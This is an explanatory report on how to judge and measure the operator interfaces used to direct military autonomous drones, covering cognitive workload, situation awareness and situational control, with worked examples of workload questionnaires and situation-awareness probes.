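# Cognitive workload, situation awareness and situational control in military interfaces to autonomous systems

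## What a warfighter interface does and the three criteria it is judged by

A warfighter interface is the set of displays, controls, alerts and spoken or written commands through which military personnel direct and monitor a machine. For most of the history of air combat, that machine was the pilot's own aircraft. The US Air Force now wants fighter pilots to direct nearby uncrewed jets while also flying and fighting in their own. Onboard software flies the drones, and the pilot uses the interface to give them orders, monitor how the drones carry them out and step in if something goes wrong.

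Such an interface is judged by three criteria: how much mental effort it requires of the operator (cognitive workload), how well the operator understands the situation (situation awareness), and whether the operator can still change the outcome (situational control). Military programmes have prioritised these criteria differently.

### The drone wingman programme

The US Air Force's drones, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), are meant to extend the sensors and weapons of crewed fighters and to take on risks that would otherwise fall to pilots, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The first production contracts, awarded in June 2026, cover General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. The US Air Force's *Air Force advances future of air superiority with CCA contracts* gives the service's goals as more than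 150 aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in all. Airforce Technology's *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test* reports that the service also wants 500 combat-ready aircraft by 2032.

The Air Force is buying the drones' airframes separately from the software that flies them. Six companies are in the software contract pool, three of them are already competing, and the service plans to pick a primary supplier by summer 2027. One of the three, Shield AI, expects the Air Force eventually to fly a sortie, update the software overnight and fly again the next day, according to UA.News' *US Air Force semi-autonomous drones fly in formation for the first time*, which relays a Defense News report. If that happens, a pilot's sense of how a drone will react could go out of date between flights, and the interface would have to compensate.

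Flight tests have moved quickly. In February 2026 an F-22 pilot commanded an MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics drone, which flew to waypoints, held patrol patterns and carried out simulated attacks on airborne threats, according to Air Force Times' *F-22 Raptor, MQ-20 drone complete manned-unmanned flight exercise* (2026). In October an F-22 pilot directed a prototype of the FQ-44 itself. The pilot gave broad tactical instructions and the drone's software turned them into manoeuvres, though the Air Force did not disclose which ones, according to Airforce Technology. Stassis (2026) reported in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* that later that month several CCAs flew in formation and practised long-range air combat tactics using Shield AI's software. These flights demonstrate the datalinks and the software but do not establish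 how much attention the pilot has left for the fighter.

Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, the military deputy in the Air Force's acquisition office, spoke on 1 December 2026 at I/ITSEC, a military training and simulation conference. He described a "massive cognitive load that is literally overwhelming the ability of our operators" (Trevithick, 2026, *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*). That remark was about operators in general. On CCA, he said the service would draw data from nearly every sensor it has, try to make sense of it, and pass the result to a person making lethal decisions. If the decision did not feel largely intuitive, the designers had more work to do. His model was the mobile phone, which is very complex inside but simple to use. He warned that without care the Air Force risked "drowning people in the data once we get it all connected".

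The quoted remarks are a senior official's judgment of where the difficulty lies, and they contain no measurements. They are still some evidence because his office oversees both buying and testing. No CCA has yet entered operational service, and the Air Force has not settled how many drones each pilot will direct. Past proposals range from three to eight.

The hardware is also unsettled. FlightGlobal's *F-22 successfully controls uncrewed MQ-20 in demonstration flight* describes an F-22 pilot using a tablet to direct an MQ-20 in October 2025. Southern Maryland News Net's *F-35 pilots and Navy Collaborative Combat Aircraft Hone Tactics* reports that Navy F-35 pilots have used touchscreens to control several simulated drones. But a General Atomics vice president has conceded that managing a tablet while flying a jet and operating its weapons is very hard, according to SlashGear's *Unmanned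 Fighter Plays Wingman For F-22 Raptor Pilots*, which cites The War Zone.

BAE Systems proposes a helmet that projects information onto the visor so that pilots look down less. Military Times' *As fighter pilots prepare to command drone wingmen* (2026) quotes the company's promise that the system will filter the data and present the most important part. Filtering the data is riskier than changing where it appears, because somebody has to decide in advance what the pilot will not need.

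### From operating to supervising

Supervisory control means setting goals for a machine, monitoring it and intervening when needed, instead of operating it by hand. *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems* (Cook and Smallman, 2013) examines what the change from manual to supervisory control would require of military personnel. Cook and Smallman interviewed 27 specialists in unmanned systems about present tasks and the tasks they expected machines to take over. The Pentagon planned for one supervisor, helped by automation, to do work that then took two or three people, and to do it for several vehicles at once. Cook and Smallman concluded that existing interfaces already failed to meet operators' needs.

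They also pointed out that the vehicles will improve while their supervisors keep the same limits of attention and memory. Automating the monitoring to compensate for those limits gives the supervisor another system to watch. The experts interviewed were describing what they expected of a job that did not yet exist, so the interviews are better evidence about the shortcomings of the old interfaces than about the design of new ones.

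The word "automated" is too imprecise for deciding what such a supervisor needs to see, because a machine can do a great deal at one stage of a task and almost nothing at another. Cook and Smallman built on a 2000 framework by Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens that divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

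Suppose a platoon leader sends a small drone to find out whether anyone is holding a bridge. The drone gathers information by pointing a video camera and a heat sensor at the crossing. Its software analyses the images, labels one shape as an armoured vehicle and marks it on a map. The drone then has to choose whether to stay where it is, move closer for a better view or turn back while the battery lasts. It chooses to move closer, and carries out that decision by flying a new path and keeping the camera on the target.

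Suppose the object labelled as an armoured vehicle is actually a tractor. The decision to move closer was reasonable given the label, and the drone flew the path perfectly. If the platoon leader's screen shows only the drone's position, it shows the last stage accurately but hides the labelling error made two stages earlier. To catch that error, the platoon leader needs to see the image behind the label, or at least how uncertain the label was.

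Within each stage, the machine can also have more or less authority. It might suggest a route, fly the route once the operator approves, or fly it and report afterwards. *Autonomous Horizons* (2015), a study by the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist of how airmen should work with autonomous systems, names six common arrangements. The table applies them to the bridge.

| Arrangement | What happens at the bridge |
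|---|---|
| Fully manual | The platoon leader steers the drone, studies the raw video and makes every decision |
| Implementation aiding | The platoon leader picks each waypoint and the drone flies to it |
| Situation awareness support | Software combines video, heat images and map, and the platoon leader decides what to do |
| Decision aiding | Software ranks several routes and the platoon leader picks one |
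| Supervisory control | The platoon leader orders a watch on the bridge, the software does the rest, and the platoon leader can step in |
| Full autonomy | The software does everything and the platoon leader cannot step in |

Implementation aiding hands over the flying, and situation awareness support hands over some of the analysis. A drone could offer both, so the rows are not in a strict order. The Air Force office concluded from earlier research that people keep their awareness more easily when automation gathers and presents information or carries out tasks. They have more trouble when the automation generates options or picks the course of action, particularly if it is not perfectly reliable.

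An operator "in the loop" has to act or approve before the machine goes on. An operator "on the loop" watches a machine that goes on by itself unless somebody intervenes, and the Air Force office treats this as another name for supervisory control. An operator can be in both positions with the same drone, for instance when it navigates freely but waits for permission to fire. Air Force Materiel Command, summarising a July 2026 test in which a YFQ-44A launched a missile at a digital target, stressed that humans kept oversight of weapon release. An interface designer would need more detail than that, because "oversight" could describe a person who must give the order or one who may cancel it.

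"Loop" also has a psychological meaning. Researchers call operators "out of the loop" when they are slow to notice that automation has gone wrong and then slow to work out why. A person with an approval button is formally in the loop but can still press it without understanding what it approves. Adding an approval step therefore gives operators formal authority without making them more attentive.

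### Effort, understanding and the power to intervene

Cognitive workload is how much of an operator's limited mental capacity a task uses at a given time. Situation awareness is perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. This definition goes back to Mica Endsley, who was the Air Force's chief scientist when *Autonomous Horizons* appeared. Situational control is the operator's actual ability, in a given situation, to change what the system does in time to change the outcome.

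Situational control has no standard definition. The one given is a working definition, and it deliberately requires more than a stop button or formal authority. The Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist comes close to defining the term when it advises designers to "keep operator in control and in the loop", but that is a design guideline and doesn't specify what to measure.

The bridge example shows why an interface must be judged by all three criteria. If the screen showed only a green symbol and the words "on task", the platoon leader would be relaxed because there would be nothing to do. But if the video had frozen four minutes ago and the symbol had stayed green, the platoon leader would not know the current situation, and the low workload score would still count in the design's favour.

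If the interface also shows the live image, the platoon leader can see that the target is a tractor and that the drone is about to reveal the platoon's interest in the bridge. This helps only if a new order can reach the drone in time. The Air Force office says it may not, because remote control can lag by two seconds or more, links drop out, and adversaries interfere with them. If the drone acts within that delay, the platoon leader knows what is happening but cannot stop it.

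A platoon leader who is under fire and has no attention to spare needs more than a dependable link. The power to intervene also does little good without understanding, because someone who misreads the screen can recall a drone that was operating correctly.

### Which criterion comes first

Cropsey's remarks focused on reducing mental burden and making decisions simpler and faster. Five years earlier, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, had started a programme because it thought designers were already too preoccupied with mental burden. DARPA announced the programme, Enhancing Design for Graceful Extensibility (EDGE), in *Enabling Human Control of Autonomous Partners* (2021). "Graceful extensibility" here means that a person can adapt a system to circumstances its designers did not foresee, where it would otherwise fail abruptly.

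Bart Russell, who managed the programme, accepted that workload matters, because "an overloaded person cannot make good decisions". But she objected to the usual way of lowering it. The easiest method, she argued, is to give the operator less information, which reduces situation awareness. The loss may go unnoticed until the automation meets something it was not built for and the operator has to take over without knowing what has been happening. Russell thought this especially dangerous in war because war is full of surprises and AI systems handled them badly. DARPA also pointed to recent airliner crashes in which automated systems failed and the pilots could not assess the situation in time.

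Through EDGE, DARPA planned to give designers three kinds of tools. The first was models to calculate how much awareness a task demands, so that software engineers and interface designers could work from the same figures. The second was methods for assembling designs faster, and the third was a test rig for trying out an interface before the rest of the system was fixed. The resulting displays were supposed to help an operator understand how the machine works, how close it is to its performance limits and what is happening around it. In the bridge example, the screen might warn that the drone was close to the range at which it could no longer tell a tractor from an armoured vehicle.

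DARPA's web page for the programme, *EDGE*, lists the work as complete and reports no results. The programme is good evidence of how DARPA saw the problem, but the announcement and the page cannot show that the tools worked. Russell's claim that designers cut workload by cutting information is plausible, but it is a manager's reading of a trend, and neither source tests it.

Cropsey and Russell disagree less than their emphasis suggests, since both want an operator who can decide well under pressure. They differ on whether an interface can be simple without hiding something the operator will need. The phone is a doubtful model here because a pilot whose drone misbehaves in combat may need to know why within seconds, whereas people can put down a misbehaving phone and come back to it later.

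*Autonomous Horizons*, from the Air Force Office of the Chief Scientist, lists both lost awareness and added workload among the problems that automation brings, which suggests that the two do not always trade off against each other. Awareness falls because interfaces give too little feedback, people watch passively instead of acting, and vigilance can slip after as little as 30 minutes of monitoring. Workload can rise because operators have to work out what the automation is doing, which is less visible work than the manual tasks it replaces. In aircraft, automation has often removed work during the quiet cruise and added it during take-off and landing, when pilots were already busy.

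So a designer who automates a task may do worse on both counts. The office therefore advises designers to improve the interface first, automate only where necessary, and automate as little as the mission allows. It favours automation that combines information or handles routine tasks, and is wary of automation that makes decisions. The study draws on decades of research, much of it from aviation, but it predates the present generation of drone software and does not set Air Force policy. More capable software may need human intervention less often, as the office expected, but the office also expected that an adversary would keep producing situations no designer had considered.

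On control, the office would leave most decisions about using autonomy to the airman, except when a person cannot respond, such as in an imminent collision or missile strike. Even then, it asks for a clear display of what the system is doing and a manual override. When a missile is seconds away, the override preserves the pilot's authority but gives situational control only if the pilot has time to use it.

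## Cognitive workload and how it is measured

An operator needs spare attention to notice that a drone has gone wrong and to correct it. Workload measures are meant to estimate how much attention is left. *The measurement of drivers' mental workload* (de Waard, 1996) defines workload as the ratio of a task's demand to the mental resources a person allocates to it. *Eye Blink Rate as a Measure of Mental Workload* (2017), a driving study, cites a definition of workload as the difference between the resources a job demands and the resources the worker has available. Demand and resources have no units, so testers cannot calculate workload directly from either definition and have to infer it from what operators report, how they perform and how their bodies react.

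Workload depends on the person as well as the task, so it can rise while the task stays the same. In a road experiment that de Waard analysed, 15 people drove on a busy ring road and a motorway after taking either a placebo or triprolidine, an antihistamine that causes drowsiness. They reported that the same driving task took more effort on triprolidine.

Fatigue can raise workload in the same way, so it is a cause of workload rather than another name for it. Stress is the emotional and bodily response to threat or pressure, and it can be high when workload is low, for instance while an operator waits for permission to strike. The number of tasks or drones is also a poor guide to workload. One drone flown by hand may take all of an operator's attention, while four highly automated ones need a click every few minutes.

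### Why some tasks interfere more than others

In multiple resource theory, Christopher Wickens argued that people have several partly separate pools of attention. *Multiple Resources and Mental Workload* presents the theory as a model with four dimensions. Tasks can differ in their stage (perceiving and thinking, or responding), the sense they use (sight or hearing) and the kind of information they involve (spatial or verbal). The fourth dimension separates focal vision, used to read text and recognise symbols, from ambient vision, which covers the whole visual field and is used to guide movement, such as keeping a car in its lane. The more of these resources two tasks share, the more they interfere, so two equally difficult tasks can interfere with a third to different degrees.

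A platoon leader studying drone video of a bridge can't read a text message from headquarters at the same time, because both tasks need focal vision. A spoken message interferes less because the leader can keep watching the bridge, though understanding it still takes thought. Wickens reviewed experiments on this kind of interference in 1980 and found that people generally coped better when information was split between sight and hearing than when it was all visual.

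A rival theory, auditory preemption, holds that sound helps the interrupting task by pulling attention away from the ongoing one. Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt compared the two theories in *Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources*. Participants steered a simulated vehicle while entering phone numbers that they either heard or read from a display up to 45 degrees away. They entered the numbers better when they heard them. Both theories predict that gain, but they differ on how sound affects the steering. A tester who measures only how quickly a pilot responds to a drone's spoken reports could therefore miss harm to the pilot's own flying.

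### Overload and underload

De Waard divided the relation between demand and performance into regions. The table applies them to a drone operator.

| Region | The operator's condition | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| D | Too drowsy or bored to stay engaged | Poor |
| A1 | Has little to do and works at staying alert | Good |
| A2 | Copes comfortably | Good |
| A3 | Faces high demand and tries harder to keep up | Good |
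| B | Can no longer make up for rising demand with effort | Falling |
| C | Overloaded | Poor |

Performance is equally good in A1, A2 and A3, so a tester who measures only performance cannot tell a comfortable operator from one who is close to the limit. In this model, reducing demand helps an operator in A3 but may push one in A1 into D.

De Waard used the model to interpret one simulator study and six road studies. He assigned regions in advance from the conditions of each study. He expected drivers doing a memory task over a car phone to be in A3 or the start of B, and drivers affected by alcohol, a sedative or 2.5 hours of driving to be in A1 or D. The model is useful for organising results, but it doesn't give the level of demand at which a particular operator moves from one region to the next.

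### Four hours with almost nothing to do

Region D is a concern for military drone crews. MIT News' *Driving drones can be a drag* reports that Predator shifts can last 12 hours. In the same article, Lawrence Spinetta, a former squadron commander, says a crew might watch one suspected hiding place for days, weeks or months.

Hart (2010), in *Assessing the Impact of Low Workload in Supervisory Control*, recreated that kind of boredom in a laboratory at MIT. She tested 39 people in groups of three, each working independently for four hours. Each participant supervised four simulated vehicles that searched for targets, tracked them and destroyed hostile ones once the participant approved the shot. Software failures left complete data for only 30 people, who were 19 to 32 years old. Of these, 43% had military experience.

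Hart designed the task so that participants had little to do. A vehicle took almost an hour to cross the map. There were only four targets, and one became discoverable each hour. The software prompted participants to review a new plan every 10, 20 or 30 minutes, depending on their group. They had phones, books, food, internet access on a second screen and each other's company. The best performer could win a $250 gift card.

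The mission required participants to act for an average of 1.87% of the time, but they were busy for 11.4% of it because they kept revising plans and creating searches that nobody had asked for. The three groups differed in how much work the mission required but not in how much they did. Video recordings showed that participants gave the interface their full attention for 34% of the time, divided their attention for 22% and were distracted for 44%. Full attention declined over the session before levelling off in the last two hours.

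Hart counted only interaction with the software as busy time. A participant who stared intently at the map counted as idle, so the 11.4% leaves out the mental work of monitoring, which is most of a supervisor's job.

The study gives stronger evidence that boredom reduces attention than that it harms performance. People who paid more attention tended to score higher at finding and destroying targets, but the correlation was modest (0.37) and fell just short of statistical significance. The winner gave the mission her full attention 75% of the time. The runner-up, who finished close behind her, spent about two hours debating politics with another participant but looked back at his screen about 42 times an hour. The person in seventh place was distracted for 69% of the session.

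*Boredom and Distraction in Multiple Unmanned Vehicle Supervisory Control* (Mastracchio, Cummings and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment with the same design and reports that four of the five top performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. It concludes that operators can manage boredom by switching attention efficiently. This holds for a mission where targets appeared slowly and remained until found. Hart scored how quickly people found and destroyed targets, and glancing back every minute or two was enough for that, but it may be far too slow when a vehicle fails without warning.

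Hart also could not confirm or reject the idea that performance falls at very low workload. Testing it required groups with different workloads, but her participants made extra work for themselves, which removed the difference. They did better in some respects and worse in others than people who had done an earlier, much busier ten-minute version of the task.

A follow-up study, *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control* (Cummings, 2013), tested whether alerts could bring wandering attention back. Each participant worked one four-hour session with alerts and another without. The results suggested that alerts can help people who are distracted much of the time but may not suit people who can stay focused unaided, a difference that designers would miss if they looked only at the average effect.

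### Asking the operator: NASA-TLX and shorter ratings

The NASA Task Load Index, or NASA-TLX, is the best-known workload questionnaire. After a task, the operator rates it from 0 to 100 on six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (time pressure), effort, frustration and performance. The performance scale runs from perfect (0) to failure (100), so on every scale a higher number means more workload.

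The operator then compares the six scales in pairs, 15 in all, and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. A scale's weight is the number of times the operator picks it, from 0 to 5. The ratings and weights below are invented for an operator who has just supervised several drones.

| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
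| Temporal demand | 70 | 4 | 280 |
| Effort | 60 | 3 | 180 |
| Frustration | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Performance | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 290 | 15 | 970 |

The weighted score is 970 divided by 15, or 64.7. Many researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the six ratings, which here is 290 divided by 6, or 48.3, about 16 points lower. The weighted score is higher because this operator gave the highest ratings to the scales he considered most important. His low rating for physical demand lowers the plain average but has no effect on the weighted score.

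The choice between the two versions can change which design scores better. Suppose the same operator tries a second interface and rates it 60 for mental demand, temporal demand, effort and frustration, 50 for performance and 40 for physical demand. With the same weights, it scores 59.3, which is lower and so better than the first interface's 64.7. On the plain average it scores 55, which is worse than the first interface's 48.3. Testers should choose the version before they see the data, and publish all six ratings so that readers can see what contributed to the load.

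The plain average can still reveal a difference in workload. De Waard describes a 1991 road study in which drivers gave higher overall ratings when they conversed while driving than when they only drove. But a questionnaire filled in at the end reduces the whole mission to one number. An operator who had 25 quiet minutes and five frantic ones might give a moderate rating, and the designer would not learn that the interface failed during those five minutes.

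Testers can locate such peaks by asking operators to rate their workload during the task with a single number, by voice or button, every minute or two. Each request interrupts the task, and operators are most likely to ignore it when they are busiest. Testers should therefore record missed answers instead of discarding them, because they may mark the peaks in workload.

A single question can be quite sensitive to mental effort. De Waard's studies used the Rating Scale Mental Effort, a one-line scale that drivers filled in after the drive. It detected the extra effort in all three studies that allowed a comparison with normal driving (one each with a car phone, a warning system and the sedative). However, a single question can't show whether the effort came from time pressure, hard thinking or a badly designed menu.

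De Waard also reports that the same people rated the same driving task as more effortful in a simulator than in real traffic. A drone tester can therefore use simulator ratings to compare two interfaces in that simulator but should not treat them as predictions of workload in flight.

### Giving the operator a second task

A tester can estimate spare capacity by adding a second task, such as pressing a button whenever a tone sounds. If responses slow down, the main task is presumably leaving less attention to spare. De Waard distinguishes these added tasks from embedded ones, which are already part of the job, such as checking the mirrors while driving. For a drone operator, answering routine messages could serve as an embedded task, with the advantage of adding nothing artificial to the mission.

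Multiple resource theory helps explain a weakness of measuring workload with a second task. Listening for a tone uses hearing, so an operator may respond promptly while failing to keep up with three video feeds. A visual second task would reveal the strain on vision but would also add to it. Some operators will also neglect the tones to protect the mission, while others will neglect the mission to respond to the tones.

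Slow responses may also be a sign of boredom. In Hart's boredom experiment, participants whose missions required more action were slower to answer chat messages, even though the required work took up only about 2% of their time. Hart suggested that boredom had reduced their mental capacity. A tester who saw only the slow replies might have diagnosed overload and removed still more work.

### Signals from the body

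Physiological measures run continuously without interrupting the operator. As mental effort increases, heart rate tends to rise, the time between beats tends to vary less, and pupils widen. Electrodes on the scalp pick up changes in the brain's electrical rhythms, and optical sensors on the forehead track changes in blood oxygen.

All of these signals also respond to things other than workload. Pupils respond to light, so a bright explosion on a video feed or a turn towards the sun can mask the effect of thinking. Heart rate responds to fear, heat and exercise. De Waard noted that military flight studies routinely recorded heart rates of up to 160 beats a minute and that the extreme forces of such flying affect physiological measures. This is a serious problem for measuring how hard a fighter pilot is working to direct drones, because that work may be most demanding when the pilot is turning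 hardest.

Sensors used to measure workload can also add to it. In two of de Waard's motorway studies, drivers wore head-mounted eye-tracking equipment in one condition but not in another. The equipment narrowed their field of view and forced them to move their heads more. On a questionnaire, drivers rated how stimulating they found the road, and the results were almost identical with and without the equipment (3.7 and 3.6 in both studies). Because they rated the road rather than their own effort, the questionnaire was poorly suited to revealing the burden of the equipment.

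Physiological signals are most useful for comparing the same person across conditions, with light, movement and physical exertion held as steady as possible. If the signal changes, the tester has a reason to examine that part of the mission. Using the signal to adjust automation to the operator's workload in real time is much harder. A tester can discard a false reading after the mission, but an adaptive system may already have acted on it. The US Army ran an experiment in this field with aviators in 2025.

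### Predicting workload before anyone builds the interface

Predictive models estimate workload from a description of the job. The US Army's version is the Improved Performance Research Integration Tool, or IMPRINT. An analyst breaks a mission into tasks, estimates how long each one lasts and how heavily it loads vision, hearing, thinking and movement, and simulates the mission. When tasks overlap, the program combines their loads and identifies the peaks in workload.

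This kind of model can show a designer, before anything is built, whether an operator will have time for the planned tasks. In a simplified example, an operator has to check each of four vehicles every two minutes, and each check takes 20 seconds. Checking occupies 80 of every 120 seconds, or 67% of the operator's time. A message that takes 30 seconds to answer raises the figure for those two minutes to 92%, and a second message of the same length would not fit.

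The prediction's accuracy depends on the analyst's assumptions about what people will do. Hart's experiment illustrates the problem, although it did not use IMPRINT. From an earlier study and pilot tests, she expected her three groups to be busy for 15%, 10% and 5% of the time. The work the mission required took only 2.4%, 1.7% and 1.6% of the time, and the work people invented for themselves erased the difference between the groups. Operators also skip checks, misunderstand displays and find shortcuts. Models are most useful for finding impossible schedules early, but a design that passes this check still needs testing with people.

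### The search for a red line

The invented NASA-TLX score of 64.7 can't give buyers the fixed limit on operator workload that they would like. People use the scale differently, different tasks affect its ratings differently, and leaving out the weights would have lowered this score by 16 points without any change in the mission. Under a fixed limit of 60, the first interface would have failed with the weights and passed without them.

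De Waard describes a more concrete approach from traffic research, in which his colleague Karel Brookhuis proposed critical levels for measures of driving. Most of them mark the point at which driving becomes unsafe, such as the amount of weaving that makes a car much more likely to leave its lane. De Waard declined to call them workload red lines because they mark the move from region A to region B, when performance has already begun to suffer. A useful red line would have to come earlier, in A3, while extra effort still maintains performance.

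A tester can look for a local warning level for workload by having the same operators fly the same mission at a rising pace until they start missing important things. The workload ratings they gave just before that point serve as the warning level for that mission, that interface and people with similar training. Testers should not apply that level to another aircraft.

### When the measures disagree

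Measures of workload often give different results because they are sensitive to different things. In region A3, ratings of effort rise while performance holds steady. When de Waard's drivers took triprolidine, they reported more effort, but their ratings on a separate scale of how activated they felt did not change significantly. This is possible because a drowsy person can try harder without feeling more alert. Mastracchio and colleagues found that participants' reactions to the system's prompts generally became faster over four hours while their ability to stay focused declined. The operators would have seemed to be getting better at the job if only their reaction times had been measured.

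Test results are hardest to interpret when workload ratings stay flat and performance falls. The tester can conclude that the new design or condition produced worse results, but not that workload was acceptable or that it caused the decline. The operators may have lowered their standards instead of trying harder. They may not have known what they missed, and so had no reason to report difficulty. Two tasks may have required them to look in different places at the same time without making the job feel harder. The cause may also have been outside the operator, such as a slow datalink or software that sent the drones to the wrong place.

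Further tests can separate some of these explanations. If performance recovers when the tester slows the mission down, the operators were probably overloaded. If it recovers when they have more to do, they were probably bored. If moving some information from text to speech solves the problem, they probably had to look at too many things at once. The tester should also check the system's logs to confirm that the drone received the operator's orders before attributing a failure to the operator.

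### The operator who stopped checking

The operator in the simplified calculation should spend 67% of his time checking four vehicles. Suppose he decides halfway through the mission that two of them are reliable and stops looking at them. His checking time drops to 33%. He reports low workload on the questionnaire, and his heart rate and pupil size are consistent with that. His performance also looks good, because nothing goes wrong during the test.

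The operator's low workload rating is honest, and it is correct by the definition of workload, because he is using little of his capacity on the task he is doing. But the mission assigned him four vehicles, and he is now supervising only two. De Waard treated demand as depending on the goals a person has to reach, and this operator has dropped half of those goals. A tester who credits the interface with the low score is treating the workload of supervising two vehicles as if it were the workload of supervising four.

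Workload scores therefore need an accompanying record of what the operator did, such as how often they looked at each vehicle and the longest time any vehicle went unchecked. Even that record needs interpretation, since Hart's runner-up looked away for much of the mission and still did well because he kept returning his attention to it. Hart also reports that only the first- and third-place participants said they felt busy, while everyone else chose "not busy" or "idle". A questionnaire alone would therefore have shown little difference between the runner-up and the participant who fell asleep for nearly half an hour.

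## Situation awareness and how it is measured

The operator who stopped checking two of his four vehicles had a low workload but did not know what those two were doing. Testers therefore have to measure what an operator knows as well as how hard he is working. Most of the research uses Endsley's definition of situation awareness, which has three levels of perception, comprehension and projection. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) recommends her model to US military testers, who do not agree on what situation awareness covers and have no standard way to measure it.

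### Three levels and a failing data link

Suppose an operator is watching four drones, each covering one stretch of a road that a supply convoy will soon use. Drone 3 flies behind a ridge and its data link begins to fail.

Perception here is seeing that Drone 3's signal has dropped from four bars to one and that its video last updated 20 seconds ago.

Comprehension is realising that the ridge is blocking the signal and that the image of an empty road on the screen is out of date. Drone 3 can no longer show the operator whether the road is clear.

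Projection is expecting the link to fail completely within a minute, knowing that the drone is programmed to wait 30 seconds and then fly home, and realizing that this will leave one stretch of road unwatched just as the convoy reaches it.

An operator can succeed at one level and fail at the next. If he notices the frozen video but blames the camera, he has perceived the problem without understanding it. If he understands the problem but doesn't know about the automatic return, the drone's departure will surprise him. These failures need different remedies. A larger signal indicator helps someone who missed the drop in signal, while someone who didn't expect the drone to leave needs a countdown to its return.

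Experience makes all of this faster, but it can also mislead. Green and colleagues note that experts pick out the most relevant information almost automatically and can miss whatever contradicts their expectations. Their example is an air traffic controller who overlooks an aircraft whose type doesn't match the one on its flight strip. A drone operator who has seen the signal flicker behind the same ridge on every pass may likewise dismiss a drop caused by enemy jamming.

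Awareness in this sense covers only the knowledge that the task requires, so adding information to a screen does not necessarily increase it.

### The battlefield and the automation

The operator needs to know about both the battlefield and the machines he is using to watch it. The battlefield includes the convoy, the road and anyone waiting beside it. Awareness of the automation means knowing its mode (what it is doing now), its limits (when it stops working properly) and its next action. For Drone 3, the mode might be "follow the road", one limit might be that it loses signal behind high ground, and the next action might be to fly home.

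An operator can understand the tactical situation well but the autonomous system poorly, or the reverse. For example, one operator might know where an ambush is likely but wrongly believe that a drone will hold its position if the link fails. Another might know the lost-link routine but not have heard that the convoy has changed route.

The two kinds of awareness are connected because most of what the operator knows about the road comes from the drones. If he mistakes a frozen picture for a live one, he is wrong about the automation and may therefore be wrong about the road. A tester who asks only about the road will find the error about the road but not its cause.

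*Situational Awareness in the Commercial Aircraft Cockpit*, a 1990 paper, treated situation awareness as the crew's continuing ability to monitor and understand the aircraft, its systems and its environment. It also argued that staying aware takes attention and reasoning and is therefore part of the crew's workload.

### One person's awareness and a team's

Suppose ten facts matter to the convoy's safety. The drone operator knows seven of them and the convoy commander knows six, including four that the operator also knows. Together they know nine. Researchers call this combined knowledge "team awareness" and the overlap of four facts "shared awareness".

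A large overlap in what people know isn't always desirable. The commander needs to know that a stretch of road is about to go unwatched, but has no use for the battery level of Drone 2. Testers therefore have to decide in advance which facts each person needs. If they test only the operator, he may answer every question about Drone 3 correctly while the convoy drives on because nobody warned its commander.

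Some researchers treat awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. They focus on how information moves through the system, including warnings on a display nobody is reading. The idea suits drone operations well but is hard to turn into a test. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier reviews covering at least 477 studies, found few tools that measure awareness at this level. Most of the work it traced modelled how information is connected and did not measure awareness directly.

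### Writing the questions

The most direct way to measure awareness is to ask operators factual questions about the situation and check the answers. To choose the questions, testers use goal-directed task analysis. They interview experienced operators, list the goals of the job and the decisions each goal involves, and work out what an operator must perceive, understand and anticipate to make those decisions. For the four drones, the analysis might produce questions like these.

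| Level | About the battlefield | About the automation |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Where is the convoy now? | Which drone has the weakest link? |
| Comprehension | Which stretch of road is most exposed to an ambush? | Which drone's picture is too old to rely on? |
| Projection | Which stretch will the convoy reach next? | What will Drone 3 do if its link fails? |

The scoring is objective, but the choice of questions depends on expert judgement. If the experts forget to ask about the lost-link routine, an operator who does not know it can still get a perfect score.

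### Freezing the mission: SAGAT

Endsley's own test is the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, or SAGAT. The tester freezes a simulated mission at an unpredictable moment and blanks the screens. The operator answers questions from memory, the tester compares the answers with what was true in the simulation, and the mission resumes.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* summarizes the recommended procedure. Operators should have three to five practice runs. A mission should include at least two or three freezes, the first no earlier than three minutes in and later ones three to six minutes apart. Each freeze should last no more than two minutes and include about 10 to 15 questions.

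Testers should score the three levels separately. Suppose two operators each answer 36 questions, 12 at each level. One gets 12 right on perception, 9 on comprehension and 3 on projection. The other gets 8 right on each. Both score 67% overall, so the total doesn't show that the first operator has particular trouble anticipating events. Separate scores can also show which level a design affects. In one experiment that Green and colleagues describe, full automation reduced operators' comprehension.

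One objection to SAGAT is that blanking the screens makes it a test of memory. An operator may reasonably not memorise Drone 2's battery level because he can read it in half a second whenever he needs it, but SAGAT scores this as a lack of awareness. Endsley's review of the research found no support for a link between SAGAT scores and working memory. That makes it less likely that people with good memories have an unfair advantage, but testers should still avoid questions about details that an operator would sensibly look up.

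Another objection, from Nadine Sarter and David Woods, is that the questions can change the awareness they are meant to measure. An operator who is asked about the weakest link, for example, may check the links more often for the rest of the mission. *Measuring Situation Awareness* treats this objection as unresolved. Evidence that freezes do not harm performance or workload does not show whether they alter awareness. Asking a wide range of questions makes it harder for operators to guess what to watch.

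### Asking while the mission runs: SPAM

In the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the mission continues and the displays stay on. A signal tells the operator that a question is waiting. The operator accepts the question when he has time and may look at the displays to find the answer. The tester measures how long he takes to answer correctly, on the assumption that someone who understands the situation either knows the answer or knows where to find it.

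SPAM therefore gives credit for knowing where to look, which SAGAT does not. Its weakness is that the operator decides when to answer. When Drone 3's link starts to fail, he will probably deal with the link before answering, so the tester measures his awareness during calm periods and not during the emergency. A slow answer is also hard to interpret, because he may be confused about the situation or just busy with it. Studies have found that SPAM scores are related to workload, as we would expect if busy operators answer more slowly.

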